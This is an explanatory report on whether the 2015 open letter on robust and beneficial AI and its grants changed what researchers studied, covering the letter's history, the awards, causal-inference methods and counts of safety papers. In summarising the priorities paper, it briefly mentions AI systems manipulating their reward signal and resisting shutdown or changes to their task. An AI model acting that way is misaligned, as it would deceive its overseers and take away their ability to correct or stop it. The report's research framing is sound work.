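# Did the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI change what researchers studied?

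## What did the 2015 letter ask for, and what money followed it?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, released the open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" in January 2015. Its signatories, who included many of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), recommended that their field study how to make AI systems reliable and good for society, not only more capable. A longer document released with the letter, the priorities paper, gave examples of such research. In July 2015 the institute awarded 37 grants for this work, worth about $7 million in total, most of it from the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

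Safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, was a small field in 2015 and has since become a large one. This growth is weak evidence that the letter and the grants had an effect, because the field might have grown just as fast without them. Any claim about their effect has to account for this counterfactual. Judging the effect also depends heavily on what exactly the signatories asked for and on what terms the grants were given.

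### The conference, the letter and the pledge

The letter grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, attended by about 80 people, most of them AI researchers from universities and companies, with some economists, lawyers and philosophers. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting ran from 2 to 5 January. The sessions covered AI and the economy, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, law and ethics for autonomous systems, and whether an "intelligence explosion" (machines improving themselves faster and faster) is science or fiction. Musk spoke in the last of these. The organisers barred journalists and let nobody repeat a talk without the speaker's permission. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, paid for the meeting.

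The organisers recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by its end. The first claim may be somewhat overstated, because at least some senior people were thinking about the subject well before 2015. The letter refers to a presidential panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI society, ran in 2008–09. Both chairs of that panel, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, sat on the conference's scientific committee.

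Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter on the Future of Life Institute's website on 11 January. (The institute's page for the letter now shows 28 October 2015, but so does its page for a July press release, so the date probably reflects a rebuilding of the website.) The letter is four paragraphs long. The signatories hold that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effects on society will probably increase. They recommend "expanded research" on keeping AI robust and beneficial, and sum up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They don't call for a pause, a law or a particular sum of money, and signing placed them under no obligation. In the institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), the organisers explained that the letter concerned both the narrow systems of the day and general ones that might one day match people.

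The letter's mild wording could attract people who agreed on little else. The names listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, leaders in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was then transforming the field. The three founders of the company DeepMind signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. So did people whose main concern was existential risk (threats to the survival or long-run future of humanity), including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking attracted press coverage. More than 4,000 people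 had signed by 18 January, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, and the total is now 11,251. The names matter more than the total because they show that the heads of the field's main societies and several of its strongest laboratories were willing to endorse the topic in public, though not that any of them meant to work on it.

On 15 January, four days after the announcement, Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for a research programme. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that most of the money would go to technical research (CSER, 2015). Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted Musk as saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. The institute later also said that the signatures moved him to give. That may be right, but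 Musk had also attended the conference and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, as its announcement of the gift noted. He might have funded something similar without the letter, which makes the effects of the letter and of the grants hard to separate.

### What the priorities paper lists

Russell wrote the priorities paper with Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. A 12-page version went out with the letter, AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the paper that winter, and the three authors posted it again the following year. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives examples of short-term and long-term research without ranking them, and notes that the list is not exhaustive.

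The short-term half begins with economics. The leading question is when, and in what order, machines will take over various jobs. Others concern wages, the disruption of markets such as insurance, policies for people who lose work, and whether gross domestic product remains a sensible measure in a heavily automated economy. The next questions, on law and ethics, include who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and how such a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage. They also include whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law and, if states ban them, how to define autonomy precisely enough to enforce the ban. Privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists complete the list.

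The third short-term heading, computer science research for robust AI, has four parts, and Russell and colleagues attach a question to each:

- Verification: how to prove mathematically that a system meets a formal specification. "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: how to keep a system from behaving badly or doing harm even though it meets that specification. "Did I build the right system?"
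- Security: how to prevent deliberate manipulation by unauthorized parties.
- Control: how to keep meaningful human control once the system is running. "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The word "robust" covers all four here, but most machine learning researchers use robustness more narrowly, to mean a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, changed or chosen by an adversary. In this sense, a program that reads road signs in sunshine is robust if it also reads them under snow, or after a vandal has put stickers on them. The difference matters when counting papers on robustness.

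Verification means, more precisely, proving that a system satisfies a stated requirement. For a lift controller, an engineer might write down the property that the doors never open between floors, then prove that the program cannot violate it, whatever buttons people press. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Computer scientists had already verified large pieces of ordinary software this way, including seL4, the core of an operating system. AI systems are harder to verify because a robot's designer only partly knows the environment it will move in, which makes the assumptions φ unreliable. Also, when a system learns its behaviour from data, the available statistical guarantees mostly apply to simplified settings, and even there they need impractically large samples.

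Even if a system is proven to meet requirement ψ under assumption φ, it can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the second case with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dust container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The robot meets its requirement perfectly, but its designer should have asked for a clean floor. This is a simple case of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a system's objective match what people want. A proof can't settle whether the requirement is right, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

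The long-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is conditional on AI systems coming to outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and it doesn't claim that such systems are near. The paper argues that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible, and that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment, as it is with home insurance. It also cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

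The paper then returns to the same four headings, with harder problems under each. Under verification, the harder problem is a system that rewrites itself. Ideally, it would prove that its successor is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that another system like it is reliable, unless it is inconsistent. Under validity, the paper discusses value alignment by name. Writing out human preferences as a formula looks hopeless across many domains (the paper gives the example of a utility function that encodes an entire body of law). Training by reward is also risky, because a capable enough system may learn to manipulate the reward signal instead of doing the task. One alternative the paper mentions is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching them act.

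Long-term security includes building "containers", closed environments for systems that can't yet be trusted. Control deals with systems that may resist being stopped. A system choosing the actions that best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from doing so, including an operator switching it off or changing its task. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible, and Russell and colleagues thought designing one was a tractable research problem. They mention the intelligence explosion last, quoting the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about it but also noting the panel's view that more research would be valuable.

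"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves out two topics that the field later moved towards. It mentions neural networks only in passing, as something a few people had tried to verify, and never discusses deep learning as such. Its pages on security cover software exploits, intrusion detection and containment, but not adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them. The paper's list of research topics is so broad, however, that much existing work on reliable software, machine ethics or labour economics already fitted it, so a researcher could follow its advice without changing direction.

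### The request for proposals and the 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute invited grant applications from 22 January 2015 through a request for proposals (RFP). Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists about $6 million in funding, for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years and larger grants for a research centre on AI policy. Work that only made AI more capable was not eligible. The institute gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to far exceed its 2015 abilities. Universities could keep at most 15% of a project grant for general running costs.

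Two of the funding terms were well suited to changing what researchers studied. First, the institute wanted to pay for research that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable for the usual funders. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation or a company laboratory. Second, it dropped the usual requirement for earlier publications on the topic, because it hoped to draw people into areas new to them. The terms alone are not evidence that applicants did what the institute hoped.

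Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that the institute had received about 300 applications by the 1 March deadline, asking for about $100 million in total. These figures may overstate unmet demand, because a first-round application took only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV, and many academics would write that much for a chance at $100,000 or more. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for centres. On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

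By then the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had recently made risks from AI one of its priorities, had joined as a second funder. It thought that too many good proposals would go unfunded if only $6 million was available. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 partly because Musk's money had to be paid out in equal yearly installments of $2 million, which left little room for one- and two-year projects. In a later review, it estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute.

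Sources disagree slightly on the total. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million, and Kumar's (2015) press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, gives about $7 million. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, although the awards it itemises add up to $6,704,830. "About $7 million" is accurate enough for what follows. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge for later rounds.

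In its request for proposals, the institute had guessed that roughly 50% of the money would go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. The following breakdown classifies the itemised awards by their titles and counts forecasting as policy.

| Area | Expected share | Awards | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | about 50% | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% |
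| Policy, law, ethics and economics | about 35% | 8 | $2,224,190 | 33% |
| Education and conferences | about 15% | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

By far the largest award in the middle row was Bostrom's $1.5 million, more than a fifth of all the money, for a strategic research centre that Oxford and Cambridge were to run together. The largest award for a project was Russell's, $342,727 for work on value alignment. Several technical projects closely match the paper's headings, and the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describe what the applicants planned. Alex Aiken of Stanford ($100,813) proposed a verification project to build software that draws conclusions from uncertain evidence and comes with a formal proof that it obeys the laws of probability. Dietterich's project ($200,000) was about robustness in the narrow sense. He wanted systems that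 notice when a situation is unlike anything their designers foresaw, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans of Oxford ($227,212) worked on value alignment. Existing methods for inferring what people want assume that people choose well, and he proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulse and error.

Some of the grant winners were already interested in the subject. The caption to the institute's photograph of the January conference in Puerto Rico names 13 of the 37 grant leaders, including Russell, Dietterich, Evans and Bostrom. The other 24 are more relevant to whether the money recruited people, though missing the conference is weak evidence that someone had no prior interest.

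The grants were also small for the research they had to fund. Half of the 32 project grants were for $125,000 or less, and ten were below the institute's original approximate minimum of $100,000. The organisers had pushed budgets down by telling finalists by email that a $250,000 project stood a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this pressure, together with the long proposals, might have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, and might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one award title mentions deep networks. A year and a half into the projects, the same staff were surprised by how little many of them cost. Some of the three-year grants averaged around $60,000 a year, less than the staff would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

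## How could anyone tell whether a letter changed research?

Safety research grew after the letter. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), dates the growth from 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning caused part of it. Neither paper shows how much the field would have grown without the letter or the grants.

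Nobody can observe what researchers would have studied without the letter, so anyone measuring its effect has to estimate that from something they can observe. They might use the trend before 2015, a similar topic that the letter didn't cover, or the people who applied for the grant money and didn't get it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Timing alone is the weakest evidence. If the letter worked, we would expect research on the topics it recommended to rise from around 2015, but other developments in AI at about that time could explain such a rise equally well.

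A citation is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that an author knew of the letter. But researchers often choose a topic first and then cite a well-known document to show that the topic matters. Others may change direction because of a letter and never cite it. Records outside the literature can be more informative. For example, Open Philanthropy reports that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the Future of Life Institute's request for proposals in one of the foundation's own calls. This links the letter to Munoz-Avila's decision to contact Russell, but doesn't show how much research resulted, if any.

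Following individual researchers gets closer to the question, since a field can grow by recruiting newcomers while everyone else carries on as before. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, did this for scientists in the United States after relations with China worsened. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. To measure changes of topic, they compared the journals each scientist cited in a new paper with those cited in the scientist's earlier work. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors moved further from their old topics than the others did. This was true even of papers published before their next grant, which suggests that new funding wasn't the only cause. The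 same check could help separate the effect of the letter from that of the grants.

Without a comparison group, such evidence is much weaker. *Mapping the mHealth Nexus* tracked 163 scholars who had attended a training programme in mobile health, and about 63.8% of them moved closer to the subject over the next three years. The programme may have caused this, but people tend to sign up for training in subjects that already attract them. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* also reports that scientists change topics more than they once did. The letter raises the same problem because its signatories chose to sign, whereas the scientists whom Li and colleagues studied had chosen their co-authors years before the tensions began.

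The best evidence would compare people who won a grant with people who nearly won one. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly lost. Beforehand, the two groups didn't differ significantly on any of ten traits, including past publications and citations. One near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10%. But over ten years, the losers who stayed published about as many papers each as the winners, and their papers were more often among the most cited.

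The result of comparing grant winners with rejected applicants depends heavily on which rejected applicants are included. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) made eight comparisons across psychology, economics and two other grant programmes. Winners outscored the full pool of rejected applicants in all eight, by between 2% and 60%, but scored lower than the best rejected applicants in seven. So if the winners of the 2015 grants went on to do more safety research than all the other applicants, the reviewers may simply have picked people who were going to do it anyway.

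### Interrupted time series

One standard way to estimate the missing counterfactual is to extend the old trend. An interrupted time series study fits a line to the data before an event, continues it past the event, and measures how far the later data depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method, and with their later correction the equation is:

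Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Applied to the letter, the symbols would mean the following:

- Yₜ is the outcome in year t, such as safety's share of AI papers.
- T is the number of years since the series began, and T₀ is its value in 2015.
- Xₜ is 0 before 2015 and 1 from then on.
- β₀ is the level at the start of the series, and β₁ is the yearly rise before the letter.
- β₂ is the sudden jump in 2015.
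- β₃ is the change in the yearly rise after 2015.

If the series starts in 2010, T₀ is 5. The counterfactual for 2018 is β₀ + 8β₁, and the estimated effect in that year is β₂ + 3β₃. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) added the brackets in the last term as a correction because the original equation could mislead. Without the brackets, β₂ would be the gap between the two lines in 2010, five years before the letter.

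Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They had 59 months of hospital data, and admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. The method suits that case because the ban began on a known day and hearts respond quickly to cleaner air. Research changes more slowly, and publications are usually counted by year. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives two observations on each side of the event as the bare minimum, but a line fits any two points exactly, so two observations can't show how noisy the data are.

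Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide what shape of effect they expect before they look at the outcome. Someone who tries a jump, then a bend, then a delayed bend will eventually find one that fits by chance. For the letter, it makes sense to expect no jump in 2015 and a steeper slope from 2016 or 2017. Another event that year could still explain a clear bend at the right moment, so they suggest adding a control series that the event being studied could not have affected.

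### Difference-in-differences

With such a control, one can subtract its change from the change in the group of interest. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this arguably the most popular design for estimating effects without a randomised experiment. The basic estimate is:

τ = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

S₀ and S₁ are the average outcomes for the treated group (here, safety research) before and after the event. C₀ and C₁ are the same averages for the comparison group, and τ is the estimated effect on the treated group.

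A small example shows how much the subtraction can matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Invented numbers | 2014 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 10,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 |
| Safety papers | 100 | 300 | +200 |
| Papers on a comparison topic | 100 | 250 | +150 |

Safety papers rose from 100 before the letter to 300 after it, so the naive estimate of the letter's effect is 200 extra papers. But AI research as a whole doubled, and safety would have reached 200 papers just by keeping pace, which leaves only 100 that the field's growth doesn't explain. The comparison topic, which the letter never mentioned, also grew faster than the field, adding 150 papers. Subtracting that growth gives an estimated effect of τ = 200 − 150 = 50 papers, a quarter of the naive figure.

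The example works because both topics start at the same size. If the comparison topic had instead gone from 1,000 papers to 2,500, it would have grown by the same factor, but the formula would give 200 − 1,500 = −1,300, as if the letter had prevented 1,300 papers. Researchers therefore often compare proportional growth when groups differ in size.

The estimate also depends on assumptions set out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023). The main one, parallel trends, is that without the event the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average. The event must also have no effect before it happens, and none on the comparison group. This last condition is a serious problem for a letter addressed to a whole field. If the letter prompted the National Science Foundation to fund work on the comparison topic as well, τ would be too low.

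Researchers usually check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the treatment, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences. The usual margins of error also become unreliable when only a few groups received the treatment, and a comparison of research topics may have only one treated topic.

Nobody seems to have published a causal study of the 2015 letter or the grants. A search of the preprint server arXiv found none, though a single search could easily miss one. The closest match was Ochiai and Matsuo's *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025), which applied difference-in-differences to 318,061 papers from AI conferences. It estimated the effect of deep learning, with 2012 as the starting date, and found relative increases of 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing. However, the method relies on parallel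 trends, which had failed before 2012 in most of the fields examined.

Ochiai and Matsuo also studied interpretability, research into how a model reaches its outputs, which many people count as safety research. They chose 2016 as the starting date because LIME, a well-known method for explaining a model's predictions, appeared that year. Interpretability papers did increase. But someone who chose 2015 and credited the letter would probably get a similar result from the same papers. The method can measure a change around a chosen date, but it can't identify which event near that date caused it.

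### How the counting can go wrong

All these methods need a count of safety papers, which several things can distort. The simplest is the growing number of AI papers, which makes almost every topic look as if it is gaining interest. Dividing by the total helps, but the mix of papers changes too. If the number of applied deep learning papers rises sharply, safety's share can fall even while more people work on it than ever.

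Researchers can also relabel old work. Someone who has spent ten years verifying software can add a sentence about safe AI to the next abstract and change nothing else. The priorities paper was broad enough to make this easy, and funding gives researchers a reason to do it. A year and a half into the grants, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety while the researchers continued work they "would have carried out anyway".

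Search terms cause a related problem. Some phrases in use today were rare or nonexistent before 2015, so a search for them will show growth from almost nothing regardless of what happened to the research. A search for "value alignment", for instance, would miss much of the earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Searching for old and new names together helps. Tracking citations also helps, because it is easier to put a new term in an abstract than to change which work a paper cites.

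Research also takes time to appear in print. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) expected most of the funded projects to start by September 2015, and they could run for three years. Their papers should therefore appear mainly from 2016 to 2019. Most papers published in 2015 reported work that began before the letter, so a surge in that year would be evidence that the letter was not the cause.

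Finally, people and programs that sort papers into "safety" and "not safety" draw the line in different places, and the mix of topics within safety research changes over time. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from a combined 18% to 60%. A classifier that left out interpretability and related work would miss more than half of the 2020 papers but only about a third of the 2025 ones. The growth factor it measured between those years would be about one and a half times that of a classifier that included them.

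### The study that would come closest

The 2015 grants competition could in principle support a study like the one by Wang and colleagues. About 75 applicants reached the final round, and 37 won. A researcher would use the review panel's scores to compare the lowest-scoring winners with the highest-scoring losers. The roughly eight projects that won only because Open Philanthropy added money would be natural candidates for the first group. The outcome might be the share of each person's papers that were about safety, measured in 2012–14 and again in 2017–19, with difference-in-differences to remove any initial gap between the groups.

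Outsiders can't compare funded applicants with rejected ones because they don't know who was rejected. The Future of Life Institute had promised applicants "confidential expert peer review", and Open Philanthropy wrote that it could not share rejected proposals. But Open Philanthropy had seen all the proposals and the panel's written reports, so the two funders at least had the material for such a study.

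They would still have very few people to study. Suppose half the winners and half the other finalists went on to publish safety papers. With 37 people in one group and 38 in the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 23 percentage points either way. With Wang and colleagues' sample, it would be about 6 points. Restricting the comparison to people near the cutoff would make the margin even wider.

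The competition also contains an even smaller natural experiment. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 first-round applications, and ten advanced, probably because of his support. The panel later funded four and rejected four, and Open Philanthropy isn't sure what happened to the other two. Eight teams are far too few for a statistical comparison, but anyone who knew their names could look up what each did next.

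Even with full records, the comparison would measure only part of the programme's effect. The rejected finalists had read the call and spent weeks devising a safety project, and if that changed their interests, the gap between winners and losers would be smaller than the programme's full effect. Some may also have found money elsewhere. In the NIH data, near-miss scientists received $0.27 million less per person from the agency over the first five years, but the gap closed over the next five. Since both groups knew of the letter, comparing them would show almost nothing about whether the letter itself had an effect.

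### What each explanation predicts

The available data can still favour one explanation over another, provided the predictions are fixed in advance.

| Explanation | Safety's share of AI papers | Which topics grow | Who writes the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter persuaded researchers | Rises faster from 2016 or 2017 than before | Those in the priorities paper, including unfashionable ones | Established researchers who change topic, many of them without a grant |
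| The grants paid for new work | Rises slightly from 2016 to 2019 | Those of the 37 projects | Grant winners and their co-authors, doing work they had not done before |
| The growth would have come anyway | Was already rising, or rises in step with deep learning | Those that deep learning makes urgent, listed or not | Mostly people with no link to the letter or the grants |
| Old work took a new label | Rises in keyword searches, much less in citation patterns | Those with new names | The same people, citing the same literature as before |

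More than one of these may be true. The letter might have persuaded a few hundred people during a boom that would have happened anyway, which would make the first row hard to detect in totals for the whole field. Comparing individual topics is a sharper test. The priorities paper has a heading for verification but never mentions adversarial examples, the altered inputs that make a classifier fail. If the letter steered research, work on verifying AI systems should have grown faster than work on comparable topics after 2015. Research on adversarial examples should have grown quickly even without the letter if deep learning drove the growth.

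## Did safety's share of AI research rise after 2015?

Safety research makes up a much larger share of AI research today than it did in the late 2010s. It is less clear whether the share began to rise soon after the letter, because the datasets that measure a share start in 2017 or later, and those that go back before 2015 count safety papers without comparing them to the rest of the field. The steepest growth began in 2023, eight years after the letter.

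### Counts that reach back before 2015

Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the years 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase from 2015. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched the same database up to 20 June 2025 for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in a title, abstract or keyword list. They found 608 publications, the earliest from 1995. They report that 81.58% appeared in the last five years, which, judging by their yearly figures, means January 2021 to June 2025.

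For the letter, the earlier years matter more:

| Year | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 19 | 31 |

The number of safety publications did not jump in 2015 or 2016, but it rose quickly after that. A straight line fitted to 2011–2014 predicts about three publications in 2019, and there were 31. This delay is roughly what we would expect if the letter or the grants had increased safety research.

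This is still weak evidence for an effect. The excess in 2019 is only 28 publications, and the figures aren't adjusted for the growth of AI research as a whole. The search would also miss older work under other names, and its terms didn't include "robust" or "beneficial", the adjectives in the letter's title. Juric and colleagues date the rise to 2015, while Azmi and colleagues' figures show it starting in 2017, although both teams used Scopus. The starting date evidently depends on the search method, and a two-year difference is enough to change which events could have caused the rise.

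### A broader definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts far more research as safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines it as work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, verification and even user training. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the Georgetown researchers deliberately went beyond existential risk. But they excluded research agendas, so the priorities paper itself would not count.

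To apply this definition to a large collection of articles, ETO's staff first labelled a sample by hand. They wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles and kept those whose positive labels were right at least 74% of the time. They then trained a classifier on the labels the rules produced and ran it on every English-language AI article in the collection. ETO mentions publication year as one of the clues the rules could use. If the rules treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the growth in the count may come from the rules themselves.

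ETO has published three sets of results. The figures for 2019–2024 in this table are estimates from its country data, explained below.

| Period | Safety articles | Growth from first to last year | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | about 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | – | about 3% |

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to 4.15 times its earlier level. All AI research more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share at most roughly doubled. Azmi and colleagues' count, which uses a very different definition, grew by nearly the same factor, 4.5, from 10 to 45.

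ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* added data for 2023 and found an especially large jump that year. It also found that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. At those averages, safety's 2% of the articles would have about 3.5% of the citations.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. The almanac's figures imply that about 3% of AI articles are on safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation, which is 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. It lists 459,932 AI articles with an author in China, which is 25% of all AI articles, so that total is about 1.84 million.

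The change from 2% to 3% does not establish a trend, because ETO also revised its records between releases. The 2018–2023 data include about 45,000 safety articles, of which 30%, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The 2019–2024 data include only 11,829 such articles, even though they replace 2018 with 2024, when Americans published much more on safety. Changes to the underlying records must explain the drop, so the three releases cannot be combined into one series.

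The growth rates within the latest release are safer to use. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors grew by 66% and all AI articles with American authors by 35%, so safety's share of American AI research rose by about a quarter (1.66 / 1.35 = 1.23). In China, safety articles grew by 365% and all AI articles by 119%, so the share more than doubled. Most of the letter's best-known signatories worked in North America or Britain, so if its influence were still driving growth, we might expect the share to have grown faster in America than in China. However, some of the difference may just be China catching up from a much lower level. Over the whole period, safety made up about 1.5% of Chinese AI articles and 4.5% of American ones.

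### The three main machine learning conferences

The most detailed record of safety's share begins in 2019. For a project published in 2026, researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

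The model put each paper into one of four classes. The "AI safety" class covered work on the risks of the most advanced systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people intended. The other classes were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. It also assigned each of these to one of 17 subtopics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

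| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the conferences also accepted many more papers of every kind. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the growth of the share:

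- Safety papers: 999 / 9 = 111
- All accepted papers: 11,979 / 2,701 = 4.4
- Safety's share: 111 / 4.4 = 25

The group published its results before NeurIPS 2026. Adding that conference would raise the count for 2026 but probably wouldn't change the share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares. More lenient reviewing doesn't explain the rise, because acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%.

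The 25-fold figure is less reliable, however, because it starts from only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model had labelled five more papers from that year as safety, the share would have grown 16-fold. A comparison starting in 2022, with 48 safety papers, is more reliable, and the share still grew almost ninefold over the next four years.

Two features of the design could exaggerate the growth. The conference data leave out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. If safety researchers mostly wrote for workshops in 2019 and now get into the main programme, the share would rise without them doing more work. Also, a model that reads only titles and abstracts can't easily detect existing kinds of work relabelled as safety. The group published its prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so others can at least check individual decisions.

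### Why the datasets disagree

The datasets differ in size by a factor of more than 100. For 2019–2024, Azmi and colleagues found 445 publications in Scopus, the conference project found 585, and ETO's data imply about 56,000.

The estimates differ mostly because they define safety differently. ETO's definition includes an article that explains why a medical classifier flagged a scan, even if the article never uses the word "safety". The conference model would probably put that article under reliability and explainability instead, and the Scopus search would find it only if its title, abstract or keywords contained one of two phrases. ETO also covers AI articles of all kinds, while the conference project covers only three highly selective venues. Over those six years, safety was about 3% of AI research by ETO's definition and 1.9% of the conference papers.

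Other ways of drawing the boundary give other totals. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. The search began with about 350 known safety papers and added roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then kept those it was confident were about safety. Because the search favoured work that cites the initial 350, it could easily miss researchers with no ties to that literature. Its author also judged that most of the papers were not substantive, and thought that many academics write them mainly to build a reputation. This is the impression of one person who was new to the field, but if it is right, useful research has grown less than any of these counts suggest.

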